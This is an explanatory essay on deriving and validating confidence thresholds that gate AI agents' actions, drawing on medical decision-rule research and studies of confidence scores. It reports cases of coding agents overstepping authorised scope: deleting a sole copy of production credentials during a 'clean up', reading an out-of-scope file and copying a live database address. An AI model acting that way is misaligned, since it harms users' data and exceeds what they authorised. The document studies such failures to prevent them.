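# Deriving and validating confidence thresholds for the actions of AI agents

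## What a confidence threshold rule is and how medicine tests such rules

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Some of these actions do harm. To prevent harmful actions without having a human review every step, people who deploy agents often use a confidence threshold rule. The rule lets the agent act only if a number, the confidence score, reaches a set value, the threshold. Otherwise the agent must stop, ask or refuse.

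Designers often pick the threshold by hand. Doctors have used rules of a similar form for decades to decide who needs an X-ray or a blood test and who can go home. Medical researchers have worked out a sequence of tests that such a rule should pass before anyone relies on it. Applying that whole sequence to AI agents is a proposal, not an established standard, and the case for it depends on how well the comparison with medicine holds.

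### The parts of a threshold rule

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes an agent that fixes faults in charging stations for electric cars. The agent diagnoses a fault, selects a repair and computes its confidence in that repair. Above 0.90, it makes the repair without telling anyone. Between 0.85 and 0.90, it makes the repair and notifies an operator. Between 0.70 and 0.85, it waits for a human to confirm the repair, and below 0.70 it leaves the fault to a human.

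The rule has four parts. The first is the kind of action it governs, here repairs to a charger. The second is a score, which the system computes by weighing signs that the repair is right against signs that it is wrong and mapping the result to a number from 0 to 1. The designers fitted the weights on 2,000 recorded actions with labelled outcomes. The third part is a threshold. This rule has three, and the one at 0.85 separates acting from waiting. The fourth is what the agent does when the score is below 0.85, which here is to escalate the decision to someone else.

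The effect of a threshold depends on the score it is applied to. A language model's statement that it is "85% sure" is a different quantity from a probability of 0.85 produced by a regression fitted to outcomes, so a threshold of 0.85 would allow a different set of actions for each. The score can also come from a guard, a separate model that judges the action before it runs, such as the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A score is calibrated if, for example, actions scored 0.85 turn out right 85% of the time, and it discriminates if good actions get higher scores than bad ones. A score can have either property without the other.

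*Act or Escalate?* (2026) states the simplest version formally. The agent estimates the probability *p̂* that its prediction matches what the human wants, escalates if *p̂* is below the threshold *τ*, and otherwise acts. Working systems usually add other conditions. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Only the first condition is a threshold rule in the sense used here. The condition on irreversible actions doesn't use a score, so an agent that is 99.9% confident must still ask before it deletes files. The spending limit does use a number, but it applies to a price the agent can look up rather than an estimate of whether the agent is right. A flat prohibition ("never touch the production database") is stricter still,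 since neither confidence nor a human's approval permits the action.

Flat prohibitions and threshold rules also fail differently. A flat prohibition causes harm when someone has written the wrong list or the agent fails to recognise that an action is on it. A threshold rule makes some mistakes even when everyone does their job, because no available score perfectly separates good actions from bad ones, so someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

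It is also unclear who should be responsible for the threshold. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) includes a questionnaire about AI agents that prescribe drugs. The paper defines escalation much as above, with the agent halting and sending the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set threshold. One question is who should bear primary responsibility for setting that threshold. The possible answers include the AI company, a regulator, the hospital, an independent clinical board, the clinician who will review the cases, and a body that includes patients.

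### Counting a rule's errors

In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A threshold rule stops 80% of the harmful actions and 1% of the acceptable ones.

| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stops the action | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Rule lets it run | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

In medicine, a "positive" case is one that has the condition the test looks for, so a harmful action here corresponds to a patient who has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that the rule stops, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the rule stops, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, the specificity, which is 99% here. Prevalence is the share of all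 proposed actions that are harmful, here 0.1%.

The positive predictive value is the share of stops that are right. It is 80 out of 1,079, about 7%.

That figure reflects how rare harmful actions are and is not a sign of a broken rule. Acceptable actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the acceptable actions is still far more than 80% of the harmful ones. If 10% of 100,000 actions were harmful, a rule with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would stop 8,000 harmful actions and 900 acceptable ones, and about 90% of its stops would be right. Positive predictive value therefore depends on prevalence as well as on the rule, and a buyer can learn little about ordinary use from a value that a vendor quotes from a test set full of attacks.

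Accuracy is an even less useful measure. The rule in the table classifies 98,981 of the 100,000 actions correctly (99.0%), but a rule that never stopped any action would score higher, at 99.9%.

Each threshold has one sensitivity and one false-positive rate, which together are called its operating point. Requiring higher confidence before the agent may act usually stops more harmful actions, but also more acceptable ones. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports runs in which raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 reduced the share of decisions the agent made alone from 69.1% to 43.9%. At 0.5, 250 of the agent's 251 autonomous decisions were valid, so a stricter threshold could have prevented only one invalid decision, which was recoverable. However, one error in 251 is statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 2%, and the paper presents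 these results as outcomes of the runs, not as guarantees.

### The Ottawa ankle rules

The best-known example of the medical method concerns twisted ankles. Around 1990, emergency departments X-rayed nearly everyone who came in with one, although fewer than 15% had a fracture, according to *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003). *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) notes that most doctors thought a fracture highly unlikely in the patients whose X-rays came back clear, but ordered the X-rays anyway. In the terms of the table, an X-ray is a stop, and the existing practice had a sensitivity near 100% and a false-positive rate nearly as high.

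Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa set out to find a rule that would spare some of these patients an X-ray without missing fractures. They began by checking that the problem was real. A master's thesis, *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the emergency department*, first measured how two large hospitals were using ankle X-rays, then proposed a rule.

The next step was derivation, the choice of a rule from recorded cases. For *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), doctors examined 750 adults, after a pilot with 155 others, and recorded 32 standardised findings for each patient before the patient was X-rayed. This order matters because a doctor who has seen a fracture on the film may press harder on the bone. The researchers checked how far doctors agreed on each finding, then used recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits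 patients by their findings until the fractures are concentrated in a few groups. The ankle rule called for an X-ray if a patient had pain near the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and at least one of the following: age 55 or over, tenderness at the back edge or tip of either malleolus, or inability to bear weight both right after the injury and in the emergency department.

On those cases the rule caught all 70 significant ankle fractures. Its specificity was 40.1%, so it would still have sent about 60% of the unbroken ankles for an X-ray, and only about 16% of the X-rays it recommended would have shown a fracture. That false-positive rate would be terrible for the invented agent, but the ankle rule counted as a success because existing practice was worse: the rule would have cut ankle X-rays by 36%. A threshold rule for an agent can likewise bring a large improvement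 with modest specificity if it replaces a human check on every action. If the agent previously ran unchecked, the same rule only adds interruptions to acceptable actions, and the harm it prevents has to justify them.

(The ankle rules have no probability in them. In effect the score is the number of findings present and the threshold is one. Other medical rules look more like an agent's. The Oudega rule for blood clots in the leg adds up points and sends patients with four or more straight to an ultrasound scan.)

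A rule tends to look good on the cases that shaped it, so validation needs new patients. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) reports two rounds of testing. In the first, with 1,032 patients, the original rules caught all 121 fractures in the ankle zone and 48 of 49 in the midfoot. The researchers then used these patients to refine the rules and tested the refined version on 453 others, where it caught all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures. Because there were so few midfoot fractures, the 95% confidence interval for the midfoot rule ran down to 83%, which means the rule could still miss about one in six. Doctors also disagreed fairly often about how to interpret the rules for the same patient. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for the ankle rule and 0.69 for the foot rule.

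Impact analysis measures what changes when doctors use a rule, whereas the earlier stages show only what the rule would have done. In *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), one hospital adopted the rules and another carried on as before. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the first hospital and rose by 2% at the second. Patients without a fracture who did not have an X-ray left after 80 minutes on average, compared with 116 minutes for those who had an X-ray.

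Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, expanded testing from two hospitals to eight, with more than 200 doctors and 12,777 patients across the year before the rules were introduced and the year after. Doctors learned the rules from a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and posters. The share of patients who got an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital.

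That trial's evidence on safety is weaker than its main result. The researchers had no data on missed fractures from the year before, so they based the claim that misses did not increase on a comparison within the second year. Among the patients they followed up, doctors found a fracture after discharge in 0.5% of those who had gone without an X-ray and 0.4% of those who had had one. Seven patients without an X-ray turned out to have a fracture, and the doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of those cases. The rules would also have missed six fractures that doctors caught because they ordered an X-ray for another reason, mostly gross swelling. The trial therefore tested the rules as used by doctors who were free to overrule them, whereas an agent that acts alone whenever its score clears the threshold has nobody to overrule it.

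Later reviews pooled results from other hospitals and countries. Bachmann and colleagues counted 47 missed fractures among 15,581 patients, or 0.3% of patients. The miss rate is the share of fractures missed, which would be about 2% if about 15% of the patients had a fracture. Specificity varied far more, from 10% in one study to 79% in another. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa Ankle and Midfoot Rules* (Beckenkamp, Lin and colleagues, 2017) covered 66 studies and put the ankle rule's sensitivity at 99.4% and its specificity at 35.3%, with lower accuracy in the better-conducted studies.

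*Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) reports a pooled sensitivity of only 91% across 15 studies of adults. In the raw counts, two of the sixteen sets of results contain 113 of the 130 missed fractures, and the other fourteen combined give a sensitivity of about 98%. Either the rule fails badly in a few places or a few studies went wrong, and the 91% average describes neither case.

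The last stage is wider use, which has been patchy even for this rule. In a survey that Cowley and colleagues cite, 70% of emergency clinicians in Canada and the UK said they used it frequently. However, Bachmann and colleagues cite a dissemination study in which doctors knew the rule well but changed their X-ray ordering only a little, perhaps because a doctor can be sued for missing a fracture but loses nothing by ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

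### The argument for testing agents the same way

McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues (2000) divide the medical process into three steps: creating the rule, validating it and assessing its impact. Cowley and colleagues add stages before and after these, from establishing that the rule is needed to studying its cost and long-term use, and they specify how the rule may be used at each stage. A rule that has only been derived should not be used in clinical practice, except arguably where only one setting will ever use it. If validation succeeds in one similar setting, doctors can use the rule cautiously there. If it succeeds in varied settings, they can trust the rule's predictions, but they should let it guide their decisions only if there is evidence that it improves care.

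The case for asking the same of agents has four premises. One is that people must measure error rates and cannot guess them. No one can tell from a threshold of 0.85 how many harmful actions score above it. Medicine has hand-picked thresholds too. *Grasping the big picture* (Moes, Dafsari and colleagues, 2024) describes the 6.4-point cut-off of a screening tool for advanced Parkinson's disease as arbitrarily chosen. But researchers went on to measure the tool's sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off, so a neurologist can at least see the error rates that come with it.

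A rule's sensitivity and false-positive rate, which the table held fixed, also change between settings. Bachmann and colleagues grouped their studies by how common fractures were and, assuming a 15% starting risk in every group, estimated the probability of a fracture after the rules had ruled one out. It was 0.7% in the studies where fractures were rarest and 3.7% where they were most common. Because the starting risk was the same, the difference must come from the rules' own performance. Rules for chest pain have been less reliable in new settings. Hess, Wells and colleagues (2008), in *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage*, found twelve that researchers had tested on new patients, and none consistently reached a sensitivity of 98%. Studies of one rule reported sensitivities as low as 62%.

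The third premise is that an accurate rule may do no good. Doctors can ignore it, misapply it or follow it to no effect, and a table of sensitivities shows none of this. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) reports that general practitioners often use the Oudega rule incorrectly, or on only some of the patients it fits, and that it then misses more cases and saves less. Moes and colleagues want a randomised trial of the Parkinson's tools because there is no direct evidence that using them leaves patients better off. For an agent, the weak point might be the person who receives the escalation, since even a rule with excellent sensitivity prevents no harm if that person approves everything.

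Tested rules also go out of date. Heerink and colleagues note that the Oudega rule has stayed essentially unchanged for about 25 years while new tests have become available, and that researchers have since proposed simpler replacements. If the same holds for agents, their rules should go out of date much faster, because a company can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon. A confidence score of 0.85 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.85 from the old one.

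If all four premises hold for agents, it follows fairly directly that a threshold should be chosen on recorded cases, tested unchanged on new ones, checked for whether using it reduces harm, and tested again when the model, the tasks or the users change. But the support cited for the premises so far comes almost entirely from medicine, so this is an argument by analogy. Evidence from agents can test each premise separately, and may support only some of them. Agents also differ from patients in ways that may weaken the analogy. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page for an agent to read can try many wordings until one scores well, whereas a broken ankle's symptoms don't change to evade a diagnosis. However, engineers can replay a recorded agent session under a new threshold, which hospitals cannot do with a patient, so some of the stages could be easier for agents than they were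 in medicine.

Medicine rarely completes its own sequence either. Heerink and colleagues write that only a small subset of decision rules gets a proper external validation, and only a few get a formal impact analysis. The ankle rules are famous partly because they went through every step. For AI, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes something close to the full sequence for clinical systems, in four phases with acceptance criteria fixed in advance for each transition. Developers would first check the components, then run the system silently beside clinicians and record where it would have escalated or disagreed with them. Next, they would study its effect on care with clinicians still in charge. Finally, they would monitor it in use, with set triggers for recalibrating, retesting or withdrawing it. This work has yet to be done, and the plan covers only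 medical AI.

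## What the confidence number measures

Unlike the Ottawa rules, which use findings a doctor can check, such as tenderness at the tip of a bone, a threshold rule for an agent uses a number that someone must first produce. There are at least five common ways to produce it.

### Five ways to produce a score

The cheapest score uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities over the *N* tokens of an answer:

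*c* = exp[(1/*N*) Σ log P(token *i* | everything before it)]

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This score measures how predictable the wording was, which is related to whether the answer is right but isn't the same thing. For example, a model may split its probability between "the US" and "America" when both are correct, which lowers the score of either answer.

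A variant called P(True) avoids the wording problem. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) converts the difference *z* between the two scores to a probability with σ(α*z* + β), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), and fits α and β on 500 graded answers. Without that fit, the result lies between 0 and 1 but need not match how often the model is right.

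A stated percentage is ordinary generated text, so developers can get one from any commercial model without access to its internals, but the number depends heavily on how they ask. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small Qwen models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three reflected one underlying quantity, they would rank the questions similarly, but the rank correlations between them were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. In the percentage format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies gave 90 or more, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions, even though passing gives a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is below two thirds.

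Measuring agreement between repeated samples takes more computation. The developer runs the same question perhaps ten times with some randomness, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how much the runs agree. Terven and colleagues note that this misses consistent errors. An agent that misreads an instruction the same way in all ten runs would get a perfect agreement score.

A probe reads the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. To build one, researchers label a set of answers as right or wrong and train a small classifier to predict the label from those numbers. Alves and Vermeersch's probe has one weight for each of 2,304 numbers in the final layer, plus a constant. A probe needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely offer for their commercial models.

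The last method is a separate judge, a model that reads the question and the answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. A guard does the same for actions. Some judges are language models with a suitable prompt. Others, such as Laya, are "typed-decision" models, which developers build to return a probability for a fixed type of question without writing any text. (Jev, from the REFLEX runs described earlier, is another.)

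*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating these signals as interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### Confidence that what?

An agent's confidence score could estimate the likelihood of at least three things: that its answer is true, that the user authorised the action, or that the action is harmless.

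In a test described in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks a coding agent to clean up a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one, .env.old, is the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The paper classes this as a failure to infer what the user had authorised, not a lack of capability.

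Suppose an agent in that position is 0.99 confident that .env.old is an outdated settings file and that its command will delete only that file, 0.60 confident that "clean up" covers the file, and 0.70 confident that nobody needs the contents. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent deletes the credentials if its rule uses the first score, and asks first if the rule uses either of the others. The probability that all three conditions hold can't exceed 0.60, the agent's confidence that the request covers the file, however sure it is about which file it will delete.

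Whether an action is authorised also doesn't determine whether it does harm. A user can explicitly order the deletion of .env.old after forgetting what is in it, and an agent can do no damage by deleting a scratch file that the user wanted to keep out of its reach. *SNARE* (2026), a system that generates tests of this kind, records separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it overstepped. In one run that a score for task success alone would rate highly, the agent wrote the database script that the user wanted, but it also opened a file outside its scope and copied the address of the live database into the script.

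Agents appear to rely on explicit statements of what they may do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when researchers removed the sentence stating the authorised scope from the prompt. People who supervise agents also consider more than correctness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they were less likely to permit an agent to delete files, and 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

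The labels used to train a score determine which of the three it measures. Alves and Vermeersch suggest that labelling outputs for safety or compliance instead of correctness would turn their probe into a risk score, but they didn't test this. What a stated percentage measures depends on the wording of the question, and "how sure are you?" doesn't specify which of the three is meant. Nearly all the measurements in the rest of this section concern the truth of answers to factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about authorisation and harm.

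### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score reflects both the calibration and the discrimination of a confidence score, whatever that score is meant to predict. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all actions, where *p* is the action's confidence score and *y* is 1 if the action was acceptable and 0 if it was harmful. A lower Brier score is better.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Sort the *n* actions into groups by score. Group *m* has *n_m* actions, a score of *p_m* and an observed share of acceptable actions *a_m*, and the share of acceptable actions overall is *a*. Then:

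Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/*n*) Σ *n_m*(*p_m* − *a_m*)²

resolution = (1/*n*) Σ *n_m*(*a_m* − *a*)²

uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)

Despite its name, reliability is an error. It measures how far the scores are from the observed frequencies, so a perfectly calibrated score has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the overall average, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of actions, not on the scores.

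In a hypothetical set of 1,000 actions, 800 are acceptable. One score gives every action the base rate, 0.80. A two-level score gives 0.96 to 500 actions, of which 480 are acceptable, and 0.64 to the other 500, of which 320 are acceptable. A distorted version of the two-level score keeps the same two groups but gives them 0.70 and 0.30.

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
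|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 or 0.64 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.092 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.226 | 0.75 |

The last column is the area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one, counting ties as half. A score with no information gets 0.5.

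The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on it can separate good actions from bad, since 0.85 stops every action and 0.75 stops none. With the two-level score, a threshold of 0.85 stops 180 of the 200 harmful actions and 320 of the 800 acceptable ones, which is a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 40%. The distorted score has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a threshold of 0.5 on it gives the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. A threshold rule can therefore work with a badly calibrated score if the designer sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases. Calibration becomes essential when the designer picks 0.85 by hand and expects it to mean an 85% chance that the action is acceptable.

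Many papers report only the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between scores and observed frequencies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to overall accuracy reduces this error to zero. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Platt scaling, for example, fits a smooth curve that converts raw scores to observed frequencies. Because the curve always rises, it keeps the actions in the same order and can't improve discrimination.

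### Alves and Vermeersch's comparison of scores

Alves and Vermeersch ran the same test on most of these scores. Google's gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 test questions. Of these, 10,541 came from SQuAD, where the model receives each question with a passage that contains the answer. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. An automatic grader marked 81% of the answers correct. They trained the probe, and classifiers that read only the text of the question and answer, on about 75,000 other graded answers. For each score, they then measured the share of answers that could be released without review if the released answers had to be 95% accurate.

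| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | AUC | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stated | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| Judge (the same model) | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Typed-decision model (Laya) | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

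A buyer who compared only calibration errors would have picked one of the three worst scores for this job. The self-stated score took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and almost all the answers had the same value, so there were hardly any useful thresholds to choose from. At a threshold of 0.5, it let through 91% of the wrong answers. At the same threshold, the probe let through only 18% of the wrong answers, but it also stopped 24% of the right ones.

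The probe's numbers were much too low, partly because of how the researchers weighted right and wrong answers in training. A threshold of 0.53 gave 95% accuracy. A designer who set the threshold at 0.95 to get 95% accuracy would have sent more answers to review than necessary. Platt scaling cut the probe's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006. The self-stated score remained nearly useless even after Platt scaling cut its calibration error to 0.009.

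The performance of the token-probability score can depend heavily on which tokens it covers. Its AUC was 0.80 when the researchers averaged over the short answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the formatting and explanation around it.

These results may not generalise to other models or datasets. The self-stated score and the judge's verdicts came from a 2-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might well do better at both. The probe also had the advantage of training on the same kind of question, which those two scores lacked. The text-only classifiers had that training too and reached 0.80, so the probe's lead over them probably comes from information in the hidden state. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the differences between methods were too small to rank them. On six new datasets, the probe could release only a third as many answers at 95% accuracy.

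Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different family of small models, and they included agreement between samples, which Alves and Vermeersch left out because of its cost. On the 842 questions with all three signals, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error (0.037, against 0.070 for agreement between ten samples), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032). Their probe fell between the two on both measures. They had trained it to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier given only the words in the question. A probe may therefore have learned which questions tend to be hard rather than whether the model is right this time. An agent's probe could likewise learn that deletions are generally risky without distinguishing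 good deletions from bad ones.

Stated confidence is still a problem in larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Overconfidence on hard tasks is a problem for a threshold because it raises scores where errors are most common. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In the models it studied, the internal direction that tracks accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, so a model's stated confidence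 may draw little on its internal accuracy signal.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

In all of these tests, a program outside the model compares the score with the threshold. But a prompt that reads "only act if you are 80% sure" leaves the comparison to the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) studied whether models make such a comparison at all. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option factual questions in up to four phases.

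In phase 1, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, calibrated it on other questions, and separately asked for a verbal confidence rating. In phase 2, the models could also choose a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% in phase 1. Abstaining at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so GPT-4o had some skill, but not much, at choosing which questions to skip.

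To find the implicit threshold, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the decisions in phase 2:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

Confidence is the figure from phase 1, and difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right (so a high value means an easy question). The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which happens at:

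confidence = −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty)/β_C

For Gemma, the estimates were β₀ = 2.692, β_C = −5.575 and β_D = −0.837, and the average difficulty was 0.66. These values give a threshold of (2.692 − 0.552)/5.575, or about 38%, while the other three models had thresholds between about 68% and 77%. The highest, for GPT-4o, is less certain because the paper's coefficients for a regression on confidence alone give about 56%. None of these thresholds is a sharp cutoff. For example, GPT-4o's chance of abstaining fell by only about 12 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence.

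A correlation of this kind could arise without confidence causing anything, so in phase 3 the researchers intervened. They averaged Gemma's hidden states over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added the resulting vector to the hidden state, or subtracted it, while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options. This is good evidence that something in the hidden state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A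 vector built that way would partly reflect the tendency to abstain even if confidence played no part.

In phase 4, the prompt contained a threshold, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The models had to rate their confidence silently, answer if it was above the threshold, and otherwise abstain. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, and the confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions they skipped. But Gemma required a different prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only about 34% of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore don't show that it would respond to the threshold under a typical wording.

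The models' decisions also drew on their verbal ratings, which were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for the calibrated probabilities). These ratings helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers accounted for the calibrated probabilities.

### What "only if you are 80% sure" can mean in a prompt

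By Kumaran and colleagues' estimates, an instructed threshold of 80% had a different effect on each of four models. For each model, they give a line relating its calibrated confidence to the instructed threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. GPT-4o's line is 1.80 × confidence − 97.6. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was therefore as likely to abstain as to answer when the prompt required only about 46%. At an instructed 80%, it would need a confidence of about 99% to be equally likely to do either. The corresponding figures are 89% for Qwen and 84% for DeepSeek, leaving out the term for difficulty. Gemma's line reaches only 67% at full confidence, so at an instructed 80% Gemma would abstain more often than not however confident it was.

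Even when the instructed threshold was as low as 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). Each question had four options, so the best guess always had at least a 25% chance of being correct, and a model that followed the instruction would never have abstained.

Moon ran a more direct test on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold and a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only if the model's confidence was above that threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The 91% alone could therefore be mistaken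 for evidence that the models were following the threshold.

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy, so Moon also tested prompts that stated both the threshold and the probability that the model's answer was correct. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%, a threshold it had not seen in training. It answered 1% of questions, but when the prompt also told it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%. An agent's prompt contains many such incidental instructions, and any of them might have the same effect.

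These are small models, and GPT-4o is now an old one. Moon cites a test of four frontier models that did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Newer models may comply better, but compliance should be measured for each model with the exact prompt it will run under.

Until somebody has done that, "only if you are 80% sure" in a prompt can mean that the agent is allowed to stop and that the user would like some caution. In some models, a higher number will also make the agent stop more often. The phrase can't mean that 80% of the actions the agent takes will be right, or that the agent will be as cautious after a change of model or wording. It also doesn't specify what the agent should be sure of. A user can specify that by writing "80% sure that I have authorised this deletion", but this doesn't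 make the number any more precise.

Alternatively, the score can be computed outside the model and compared with the threshold by ordinary code. Moon tried this with P(True), after fitting it to observed accuracy, and the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. When code makes the comparison, raising the threshold never lets more answers through. But a score of 80% may not mean 80% accuracy on other questions, because Moon fitted the scores using labelled answers to the same set of questions. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt required the model not to reveal its rating, so nobody could check afterwards how often a rating of 80% had been right. If a program logs each score, engineers can match the scores to outcomes, count the errors at every possible threshold, and use those counts to choose one.

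## Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

The best threshold depends on how many errors of each kind it produces and how bad each kind is. If someone can state the harm of a wrong action and the burden of an escalation in the same unit, they can calculate the best threshold with simple arithmetic.

### The cost formula

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju start with two costs. Escalating costs *c_l*, the labour of the person who takes over the decision. Acting wrongly costs *c_w*, which is larger, and acting correctly costs nothing. If the agent is correct with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*)*c_w* on average, while escalating costs *c_l* whatever *p* is. Acting is therefore cheaper when

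(1 − *p*)*c_w* < *c_l*

Dividing both sides by *c_w* and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a wrong action to the cost of a review. Suppose a review takes two minutes and a wrong action takes eight minutes to undo. The ratio is 4, so the agent should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. If a wrong action destroys 2,000 minutes of work (about 33 hours), the ratio is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%.

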